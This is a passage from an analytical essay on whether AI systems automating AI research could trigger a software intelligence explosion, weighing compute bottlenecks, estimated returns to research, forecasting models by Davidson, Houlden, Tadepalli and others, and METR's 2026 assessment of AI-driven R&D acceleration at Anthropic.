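The data have a more serious weakness. No developer published its research compute for each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about nine times as much of OpenAI's compute that year went to everything else as to final training runs. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the error would affect only the constant. But if the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the one based on experiments could be badly wrong. A fixed ratio in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier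 experiments never changed. It also puts the same series of numbers on both sides of their second equation, so that equation's very close fit to the data is weak evidence for it.

Some of the paper's checks also weaken the estimate based on raw compute. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a wide margin of error. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, which is below 1. At 0.89, multiplying labour by 1,000 gives about 16 times the research. The estimate based on experiments stays close to 0 or below it in all the checks.

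*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven other researchers a year later, calls these findings inconclusive. That seems right, because the findings make it hard to be confident either way about whether compute would be a bottleneck.

### Davidson's replies

Before these estimates existed, sceptics borrowed figures from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, such as machinery, at 0.7. If the same figure applied to AI research, progress would be capped at five or six times its present speed, even with unlimited labour. Tom Davidson explained why he doubted this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he called a rough research note.

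One of his objections was to the size of the extrapolation. In studies of ordinary industries, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by only about a factor of two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. Under the formula, with equal weights and the same compute, doubling labour raises output by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2. A study using ordinary business data could easily miss that difference, but with 1,000 times the labour, output would be about 2 times its original level in the first case and 266 times in the second. This objection weakens the manufacturing figure more than it supports a higher one, and it applies equally to using Whitfill and Wu's 2.58 for a workforce of millions.

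Davidson also pointed out that estimates of how easily one input can replace another tend to be higher over longer periods, because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory may take years to reorganise, but he thought fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks. That is plausible for software, but less so where the researchers must wait for a test to finish before they know which reorganisation helped.

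The economic studies also count workers without accounting for differences in their ability. Davidson cited a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a developer became as good as its best. Their median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a bottleneck that limits the value of more researchers need not limit the value of better ones equally. An excellent researcher may avoid a hundred tests that an average one would have run.

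Most of Davidson's case concerns what abundant labour could do with a fixed number of chips. AI researchers could run smaller tests, design them better, stop failing ones early and make all the software involved more efficient. Suppose a developer has enough compute for 100 tests a week, and half of them are failures that a careful observer could stop a tenth of the way through. Stopping those early would reduce the average compute per test to 55% of what it was, so the developer could run about 180. If researchers then learned to get the same information from tests a quarter of the size, it could run about 730. Washing-machine factories, which Davidson uses as a comparison, have no obvious equivalent to these savings.

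Sceptics can accept all this and still expect progress to slow. A developer gains only once from starting to stop failing tests early, and when its experiments are as efficient as possible, it has to find further gains elsewhere. Davidson replies that better algorithms keep reducing the compute each experiment needs. He and Daniel Eth pointed out in an earlier Forethought report that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many tests on models of a given ability.

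This works only if researchers can keep learning from models of that ability. Suppose they need to test models at, say, 1% of the size of the leading model. If the developer uses the same doubling to train a more capable leading model, the test models have to become more capable too. Whitfill and Wu note that the number of tests then stays the same. A developer could avoid this by delaying its largest model and using the compute it saves for research, though a company with competitors might be reluctant to do so.

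Davidson also argued that algorithmic progress doesn't require near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If they were essential, progress should have slowed, and he thought it had not. But he was counting for the whole world, and a leading developer could have kept up its own number of large experiments by spending more. The number of researchers also grew over those years, so we can't tell from this period how progress would have gone without that growth.

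Much depends on how fast research could go with unlimited brilliant researchers and today's chips. Davidson thought a limit below ten times the present speed was implausible, and doubted one below 30 times. On that basis he considered an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1 most likely. Nobody has measured the limit, and he acknowledged that a sceptic could accept a low one. He based his own view on thinking through the possible savings and talking to AI researchers.

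Forethought's note ends with a tentative estimate of a 10–40% chance that a software intelligence explosion will happen despite compute bottlenecks. Davidson defined this as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in less than a year, without more hardware. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in one estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a rise of that size would normally take more than ten years. The remaining 60–90% therefore includes slower accelerations, such as three or four years of progress in one, and is not Davidson's estimate of the chance that compute would keep AI progress at a comfortable speed.

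### Gains that depend on scale

Davidson's case is stronger if small-scale tests are a good guide to large models. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) and his colleagues at the University of Chicago examined whether such tests had been a good guide in the past. They reviewed improvements to language models since about 2017 and tried several on a small version of GPT-2. They measured each by its compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2 means that the improved model predicts text as accurately as the original with half the compute.

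Some improvements helped at every model size. Three of these together gave a gain of about 3.5 even on the small model. They included layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing through a network within a steady range, and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute how the words in a text relate to one another. The largest gain came from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Josephson estimates that gain at 10 to 50 or more at large scale but finds little or no benefit at small scale, so a team that could run only small tests might have discarded the design.

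He drew the same lesson from multi-query attention, a way of saving memory that Google's Noam Shazeer introduced in 2019. At first researchers tried it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so the benefit was easy to overlook. Developers later used it in several large models.

Josephson accepted that leading developers do not need to test every idea at full size, but he thought Davidson had overlooked how much larger "small" tests had become. At a leading developer, a small test may run on hundreds of advanced chips, far more compute than most researchers had a few years earlier. Such tests may reveal which ideas work at scale, but researchers still need a lot of compute to run them.

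The evidence is weaker than the size of the gains suggests. Nearly all the scale-dependent improvements that Josephson found were the transformer and its derivatives, so the pattern rests largely on one invention. His team did not test the same improvements at several scales, and classified them partly from published accounts. They also left out reinforcement learning, data quality and the software around a model, which Davidson considers possible ways around the compute bottleneck. Davidson argued that the usual formula describes a process limited by its scarcest input, whereas AI researchers may need only one of several approaches to succeed.

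Hans Gundlach and co-authors reached a similar conclusion from broader data in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they found that better algorithms multiplied the efficiency of initial training by about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the scale of leading models. Over five years, these rates compound to gains of nearly 8 times and nearly 100 times.

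Even if AI researchers could invent excellent algorithms without large tests, a developer might not benefit from them until it had more training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case, in which ability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If training compute is 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 has no effect until the developer gets more training compute.

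Another possible explanation, from the same paper, is that developers found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning to use ever more compute and had little reason to look for others. University researchers, who have fewer chips, do put some effort into getting more out of small training runs. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips might do the same, with far more labour. If this explanation is right, the past dependence on scale reflects what developers wanted and is a poor guide to what a self-improving AI could achieve.

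Under either explanation, an existing stock of chips is still dangerous. A leading developer already has enough compute to train at the largest scale anyone has tried. Algorithms that help only at that scale would work on its chips immediately, even if later algorithms needed more chips.

### An experiment that would decide it

Past data can't separate these explanations, because chips became cheaper, models grew and staff numbers rose over the same years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that developers give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. Randomising would let them attribute differences in progress to those inputs with some confidence.

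A simple experiment would compare four groups of teams: one with ordinary resources, one with ten times the labour, one with ten times the compute, and one with ten times both. If extra labour helped nearly as much without extra compute as with it, compute would not be much of a bottleneck. With equal weights on labour and compute, ten times the labour alone should multiply output by 4.3 if the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, but by only 1.8 if it is 0.5. With 100 times the labour, the figures would be about 30 and 2, a difference that even a crude measure of progress could detect.

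A company couldn't hire 100 times as many people for an experiment, but it could run 100 times as many AI agents, which the paper suggests as a cheaper substitute for human labour. However, agents may run out of good ideas before they run out of compute. In one test by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, agents' progress on speeding up a small model levelled off after a few thousand dollars. To tell whether a shortage of ideas or of compute was holding agents back, a developer would need to include teams with plenty of compute, and repeat the experiment as agents improved.

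The developer would also have to test the teams' best methods on a much larger model. Otherwise a team with few chips could appear to have done well when it had only found improvements that stop working at scale. This test is the expensive part of the experiment, so only the few companies that can afford a large training run could do all of it.

A cheaper alternative in the same paper is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Their answers would be more informative than figures from factories. But high and low elasticities are hardest to tell apart when labour only doubles, and managers who have never had a million researchers can only guess what that many people would do while waiting for chips.

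## With a fixed stock of chips, would self-improvement speed up or fade?

If nobody buys another chip and AI systems take over AI research, each improvement lets the same chips do more research, so the next improvement should come sooner. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each later one takes more work. Self-improvement speeds up if the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty, and fades if it doesn't.

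### Research effort against difficulty

Economists usually compare the two effects with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies it to AI:

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is its rate of increase, and L is research effort. λ (lambda) measures crowding. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress, but if it is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of efficiency, Ȧ ÷ A, equals L^λ ÷ A^β, so it falls as A rises unless research effort grows enough to compensate. In industries from farming to semiconductors, progress has stayed steady only because research effort kept growing.

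The return to research, λ ÷ β, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Human research effort grows when someone hires more people. If AI does the research, doubling efficiency also doubles research effort, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the return is above 1, each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before.

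For example, suppose 100 AI researchers take six months to double efficiency, which is 600 researcher-months of work. Assume that their number grows in proportion to efficiency and that twice as many researchers do twice as much work per month. After the first doubling, the developer has 200 researchers. If the return is 2, the second doubling needs about 1.4 times as much work as the first, or 850 researcher-months, and takes 4.2 months. If the return is 0.5, the second doubling needs four times as much work as the first and takes 12 months.

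| Return to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 15 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 | 90 months |

### Why the doublings cannot keep shrinking

If the return stayed at 2, efficiency would double an infinite number of times in less than 21 months, and the twenty-first doubling would take about four hours. This can't happen because software has limits. No program will make a pocket calculator think like an expert, for example. As software approaches the best that a given set of chips can do, the return to research has to fall to zero.

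Suppose only 20 doublings are possible and the return falls by 0.1 with each. The return reaches 1 after ten doublings, which take about 22 months. The next doubling takes 18 days, and after that progress slows. The limit prevents infinite growth, but the first ten doublings alone let the same chips do about a thousand times as much as they did at the start.

The time each generation takes is another limit. Ord shows that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time, meaning the time to go once round the feedback loop, falls rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a successor takes at least a week, for example, no developer could follow a projection that requires a new generation every four hours.

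### Estimates from past research

Nobody has watched AI systems run a whole research programme, but researchers can estimate the return from human research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, gathered several estimates. The one they trusted most came from Epoch AI's study of image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in other fields varied from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

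Eth and Davidson thought these figures were too low for AI as a whole because they leave out most new abilities and most gains from better use of a trained model. Allowing for both raised their estimate to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more compute for experiments every year, and with a fixed stock of chips that growth would stop. The final range includes both the row of the doubling table in which progress speeds up and the row in which it slows down, so it leaves the question open. They considered a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely".

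Eth and Davidson's example of fading progress is also worrying. If the return is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI software improves about thirtyfold in ten months, which they thought might be comparable to a year of progress from all sources today. That progress would also start from systems that could already do all AI research. A developer that stopped buying chips at full automation because it expected a pause might not see one for most of a year.

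They also considered the months that each large training run takes. They argued that a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could finish in a third of the time and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model more capable. They therefore expected training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

### How much progress in a year?

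Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the size of the acceleration in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagined that a developer could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would raise research labour 900-fold while compute stayed constant. They ran many simulations of this scenario, drawing four numbers at random for each from ranges they had chosen.

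| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of pace per doubling of research labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The time each doubling takes follows from the previous one:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

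With p equal to 1, the formula gives the doubling times worked out earlier for returns of 2 and 0.5. A lower p allows for crowding and for experiments that have to wait for chips. When p is 0.3, successive doublings take 6, 5.4, 4.9 and 4.4 months with a return of 2, and 6, 7.4, 9.1 and 11.2 months with a return of 0.5. Progress still speeds up when the return is above 1 and slows when it is below 1, but the pace changes much more gradually than when p is 1. In the simulations, the return also falls with every doubling, so a return that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit.

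In about 60% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, AI made more than three years of progress in under a year, and in about 20% it made more than ten. A year of progress means as much as compute and software together have recently produced in a year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that to software, so software alone has to make six years of progress at its own recent rate to count as three years overall. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

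Much of this result comes from the initial speed-up. Six years of software progress in one year requires an average speed-up of six, and 60% of the values in the range used for the initial speed-up are above six. Ten years of total progress requires an average speed-up of 20, and 17% of the values are above 20. The headline figures are therefore almost the same as if progress had kept its initial speed all year. Across the simulations, later acceleration and slowing roughly cancel out.

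The evidence for the initial speed-up includes a survey of five researchers, whose guesses for overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times the present pace, and a formula that uses an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on labour and compute, the speed-up would be less than twofold.

The median return of 1.2 also depends on several judgements. Davidson and Houlden started from the same 1.4 for image recognition. They doubled it because better training produces more capable models as well as cheaper ones, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after training. They lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 because software would be getting closer to its limits. Each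 step is reasonable, but without the doubling for capability, the estimate would be about 0.6 and progress would fade.

To account for training time, one version of the simulation requires training to take half as long whenever the pace of software progress doubles. At a typical setting, software originally had to double five times before the pace doubled. This version raises that to six, with the extra doubling used to shorten training runs. The results hardly changed, partly because developers can let runs lengthen again when progress slows. This version assumes that developers can always use efficiency gains to shorten a run. If some part of training or testing has a minimum length, the fastest simulations would be the first to become inaccurate.

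Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses to understand what has happened, make the next system safe or assess legal risk. Their 60% is therefore an estimate of how quickly AI could improve on fixed compute if people let it, and doesn't account for the chance that they won't.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

The first author of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR, and his co-authors tried to measure the loop as it was in 2026, with people still doing much of the work. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Progress becomes self-sustaining, in the sense that it keeps speeding up with no growth in staff or chips, if:

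return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

They used 1 for the first factor because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. They used 6.5 for the third because a model's score rises by 6.5 points when its training compute grows about 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale), and they assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so each index point has to add at least 15% to research effort.

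For example, a 1% rise in efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points. If each point increases research effort by 15%, effort rises by about 1%, and with a return of 1 that eventually raises efficiency by another 1%. The second improvement is as large as the first. If either the effect on research effort or the return were larger, each improvement would be larger than the one before.

Cunningham and his co-authors had almost no direct evidence on the middle factor, so they estimated it from reports by Anthropic's staff. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed for the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% improvement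 leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on. The total is about 2.5%, so the loop amplifies progress considerably but can't sustain it.

They warn that the estimate is very rough. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes engineering work, which is only part of research. It also comes from users of Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure the distance to Opus 4.8. A lower productivity figure would put the loop further below the threshold.

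But 9% is an average, and the effect seems to have grown over the period. If, for illustration, the first eight points had made staff 20% more productive and the last eight had produced the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 15% per point, roughly at the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors think the effect is probably rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

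The first factor could change the answer as well. They took the tripling of efficiency from one study, but they list others with very different results. With research effort still tripling each year, these imply the following thresholds:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
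| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

One Epoch AI researcher estimated in 2026 that all kinds of algorithmic progress together amount to a tenfold gain each year. At that rate, the 9% would already be enough. At 2.5 times a year, an estimate for initial training only, it would be half of what is needed. So the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on a disputed growth rate and on staff reports of their own productivity.

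### Unreliable agents, friction and scarce data

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks the loop is much weaker than this. In a guest essay for the blog Noahpinion in September 2026, he estimated that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Under the assumptions of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, his estimate implies that each index point adds only about 1.5–3% to research effort. Over 16 points, that would make staff about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, compared with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. A METR survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which is much closer to the range implied by Naam's estimate. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much to trust the Anthropic staff's reports.

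Naam also cites OpenAI's figures on how often its models finish internal research tasks without help. They succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If failures were independent, an agent would complete eight such tasks in a row, about two hours of human work, only 30% of the time. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and the July figures were similar to those for January through July 2026 as a whole. On METR's coding tests, by contrast, Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people three hours.

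As Naam says, the two sets of tasks differ, so the gap partly reflects what OpenAI's staff chose to hand over. People may also give better models harder work, which could hide an improvement. And an agent that needs help every 15 minutes can still save its user a lot of time. The figures are good evidence that research could not yet run without people in mid-2026, but weaker evidence of how much agents speed up research when people work with them.

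Lambert supports his case for friction with the "complexity brake", an idea he borrows from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Allen argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. In the Jones model, the brake means a higher β and the repetition Lambert expects from adding agents means a lower λ, both of which reduce the return to research.

METR's test on speeding up a small model offers some support. People who had worked on the problem estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed gained. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their returns then fell much faster than people's did. The test covered only one task with one stopping point, though, and a better agent might find improvements that the tested one missed. Lambert is probably right that friction exists, but the models already include some of it because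 they base their returns on human research, which had plenty of friction too. His argument implies fading only if agents waste more effort than people did, or if the waste grows with the number of agents.

A shortage of good data could also slow self-improvement, leaving chips idle. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most of what looks like algorithmic progress is really better data. Some of these gains, such as removing the worst text from training data, come only once. Other data may be easier to expand, such as practice problems that a computer can mark, and AI systems could help write them. An earlier study that the paper cites found that most algorithmic progress lets developers achieve more with the same amount of data. If so, data may never become the main constraint.

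If data is scarce mainly for tasks whose answers a computer can't check, AI might improve quickly at coding and mathematics but slowly at choosing research directions. Those quick gains could sustain the self-improvement loop for a while, because it needs only the skills that improve algorithms.

Self-improvement might also produce a short spurt of progress. Suppose a training run uses 50 units of compute on a part that AI can improve and 50 on a part that it can't. Making the first part ten times more efficient reduces the total from 100 to 55. Even an unlimited gain there reduces it only to 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. Someone who saw only the first half of the spurt might easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

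### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Most of these estimates treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of less capable ones, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the best researcher in the field. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates efficiency from capability. In his model, efficiency is how much research a unit of inference compute produces on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. With chips and human staff fixed, he finds that a software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and that a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

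Suppose a developer has 1,000 human researchers and AI can do half of all research tasks. Even if running the AI cost nothing, people would still have to do the other half, and at his central value for how easily one task can replace another, total research could rise only about sixfold. If instead AI learns to do nearly everything, but the chips can support the equivalent of only 1,000 researchers, total research can't exceed that of 2,000 people, because each new task the AI learns takes chips away from the tasks it already does.

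He gives each condition its own return, which has to exceed 1. For efficiency, he estimates that the AI gets about 2.5 times cheaper to run each year at a fixed level of performance, while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. That gives a return of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of how long the tasks that leading models complete half the time would take a person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of the growth to software and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people, which gives a return of 3.45.

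Both estimates are above 1 but very uncertain. The return for efficiency could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52, and the return for capability anywhere from 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from the published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of draws. He stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, and uncertainty about its growth accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result. If efficiency gains were about 6% slower, his central estimate would fall to 1.

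The figure for capability is less certain than its margin suggests. It depends on the assumption that an AI able to do a task of a certain length can do every shorter one, and the task lengths come from only 96 test tasks. Naam's figures from OpenAI give reason to doubt that results on such tests carry over to real research. Tadepalli also leaves out experimental compute, so his model can be used to assess whether AI could supply enough research labour, but not whether a shortage of chips for experiments would waste that labour.

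### Where the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from different starting points, so the 9% is not evidence against the 60%. Davidson and Houlden begin with AI that can replace every researcher, whereas Cunningham and his co-authors estimate the effect of AI that helps them. The loop could be too weak in 2026 and still become strong enough after full automation, because a gain in efficiency would then increase the whole research workforce instead of speeding up part of its work.

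Davidson and Houlden count greater ability differently from Tadepalli. They double their estimated return because a better researcher is worth more than an extra one, and without that step their central estimate is below 1. In Tadepalli's model, mastering new tasks helps meet the capability condition, which is already met comfortably, but not the efficiency condition, which is barely met. Doing familiar tasks better counts towards efficiency, but most of his data measure only how quickly the cost of a fixed result has fallen. If those data understate the value of better work, an explosion is more likely than he estimates.

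All of these estimates derive their returns from years when developers kept adding chips. If those chips made the improvements possible, as the evidence on gains that depend on scale suggests, the true return with a fixed stock could be well below 1. Determining that return would require measuring progress with compute held constant. The estimates' main calculations also leave out the revenue from better AI, which could pay for more chips.

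It may also be hard to tell in time whether progress is speeding up or fading. At Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up, software doubles about every 11 days at first. With p at 0.3, and ignoring the gradual fall in the return, the sixth doubling takes about 10 days if the return is 1.2 and about 18 days if it is 0.7. A company that measured its software well would see that difference. But the first five doublings take only eight to ten weeks in either case, and by then the same chips can do the work that would have needed 32 times as many at the start.

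## What does the evidence from inside AI developers show?

Judging whether AI already speeds up its own development requires figures that developers rarely share, such as the scores of unreleased models. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to many of these figures, and METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. But Anthropic kept most of the best evidence out of the public version, so readers can only partly check the speedup and can hardly check whether AI was the main cause.

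### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. METR's list of what they saw, quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog thezvi, includes internal models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, code output, and spending on running AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics that were agreed beforehand and left out the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data that METR could have used.

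Without this access, outsiders would have had to rely on the company's own account. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

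### A steeper line

The main public evidence is a graph of AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgement is more cautious. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. In a year, the company would make about 16 months' worth of progress at 1.3 times the old pace, a gain it might hardly notice, and three years' worth at three times.

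The estimate is based partly on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz says the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the latest internal models. He thinks these models rule out the view that ability jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and then went on rising at the old pace, which someone could still argue from the public models alone.

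dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, redrew the graph in several ways and came to a conclusion in between. A jump at Mythos alone doesn't fit the data, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. On that reading, the underlying pace rose by less than METR's central estimate, and part of the year's gain came from a single step up to a larger family of models. dprkay also suspects that two of the internal scores come from versions of models that Anthropic released. If so, the graph has fewer independent points than it seems to, and it is hard to tell a bend from a jump with so few.

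### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR thinks Anthropic's heavy use of AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration in October 2026. It thinks AI use explains less of the start of the acceleration in late 2025, when other causes probably played a large role.

Part of the case is that METR is confident it can rule out one obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration, faster growth in training compute. Training compute was still growing, but steady growth had already supported the old pace, so it can't by itself explain a faster one. If a developer triples its training compute every year, that adds roughly the same number of index points each year. To add more, it would have to increase its compute faster, such as by quadrupling it every year, or find better methods sooner.

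METR found that interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains how workers could be 12 times as productive while the company's progress only doubles. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She notes that progress comes from both better software and more training compute, so if only software speeds up, its pace has to more than double to double the total. If software used to supply half of all progress, it has to go three times as fast, because three halves plus the unchanged half make two.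 If it used to supply two thirds, it has to go 2.5 times as fast.

For software research, Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Research output then grows with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of two to three times needs four to nine times the labour. After some months at the faster pace, researchers have used up more of the easy ideas and need more labour to maintain it. Cotra's rough guess is that this takes ten times the labour in total, which she notes is close to what staff report.

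The match gives METR's explanation some support, but Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and METR calls the staff reports hard to interpret. Anthropic had used an earlier survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. In a May 2026 review, METR criticised that survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. If these criticisms are right, such surveys are poor evidence for a large AI contribution as well as for a small one.

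Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment but has other problems. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR used the figure to estimate the increase in each researcher's total output, which was more than twofold in every model he tried. He assumed that a line of code is as valuable as before, which may not be true of AI-written code, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Eight times the code can mean far less than eight times the research. If code and everything else in the job matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, eight times the code with no more of anything else gives about 2.8 times the research.

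If AI labour did cause most of the doubling, that is also evidence about how much compute limits research. If labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, more labour alone could at most double research output, which is too little to make software progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Either the elasticity is higher than 0.5, or Anthropic's experimental compute also grew faster.

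### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's report, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, which they did. Mowshowitz says the removed parts include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, and Cotra says they include its reasons for crediting AI with the continuing acceleration.

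Readers can therefore compare the index scores with public tests of the released models, but they can't see how fast experimental compute grew, how many of the recent gains in training came from ideas that AI agents helped to find, or whether the redacted measures all pointed the same way. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff disagreed about it. It also acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

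Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That worry is reasonable for evidence that describes particular methods, but less convincing for an overall figure such as the yearly growth in experimental compute, which would help outsiders judge METR's explanation and would probably teach a competitor little. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

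### Other explanations

Spending on compute may explain more of the acceleration than METR allows. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, and Anthropic has had plenty of new money to spend on experiments and research agents. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. If compute for experiments had been tripling each year and began to grow fivefold, researchers could test more ideas, and progress would speed up even if AI agents didn't help at all.

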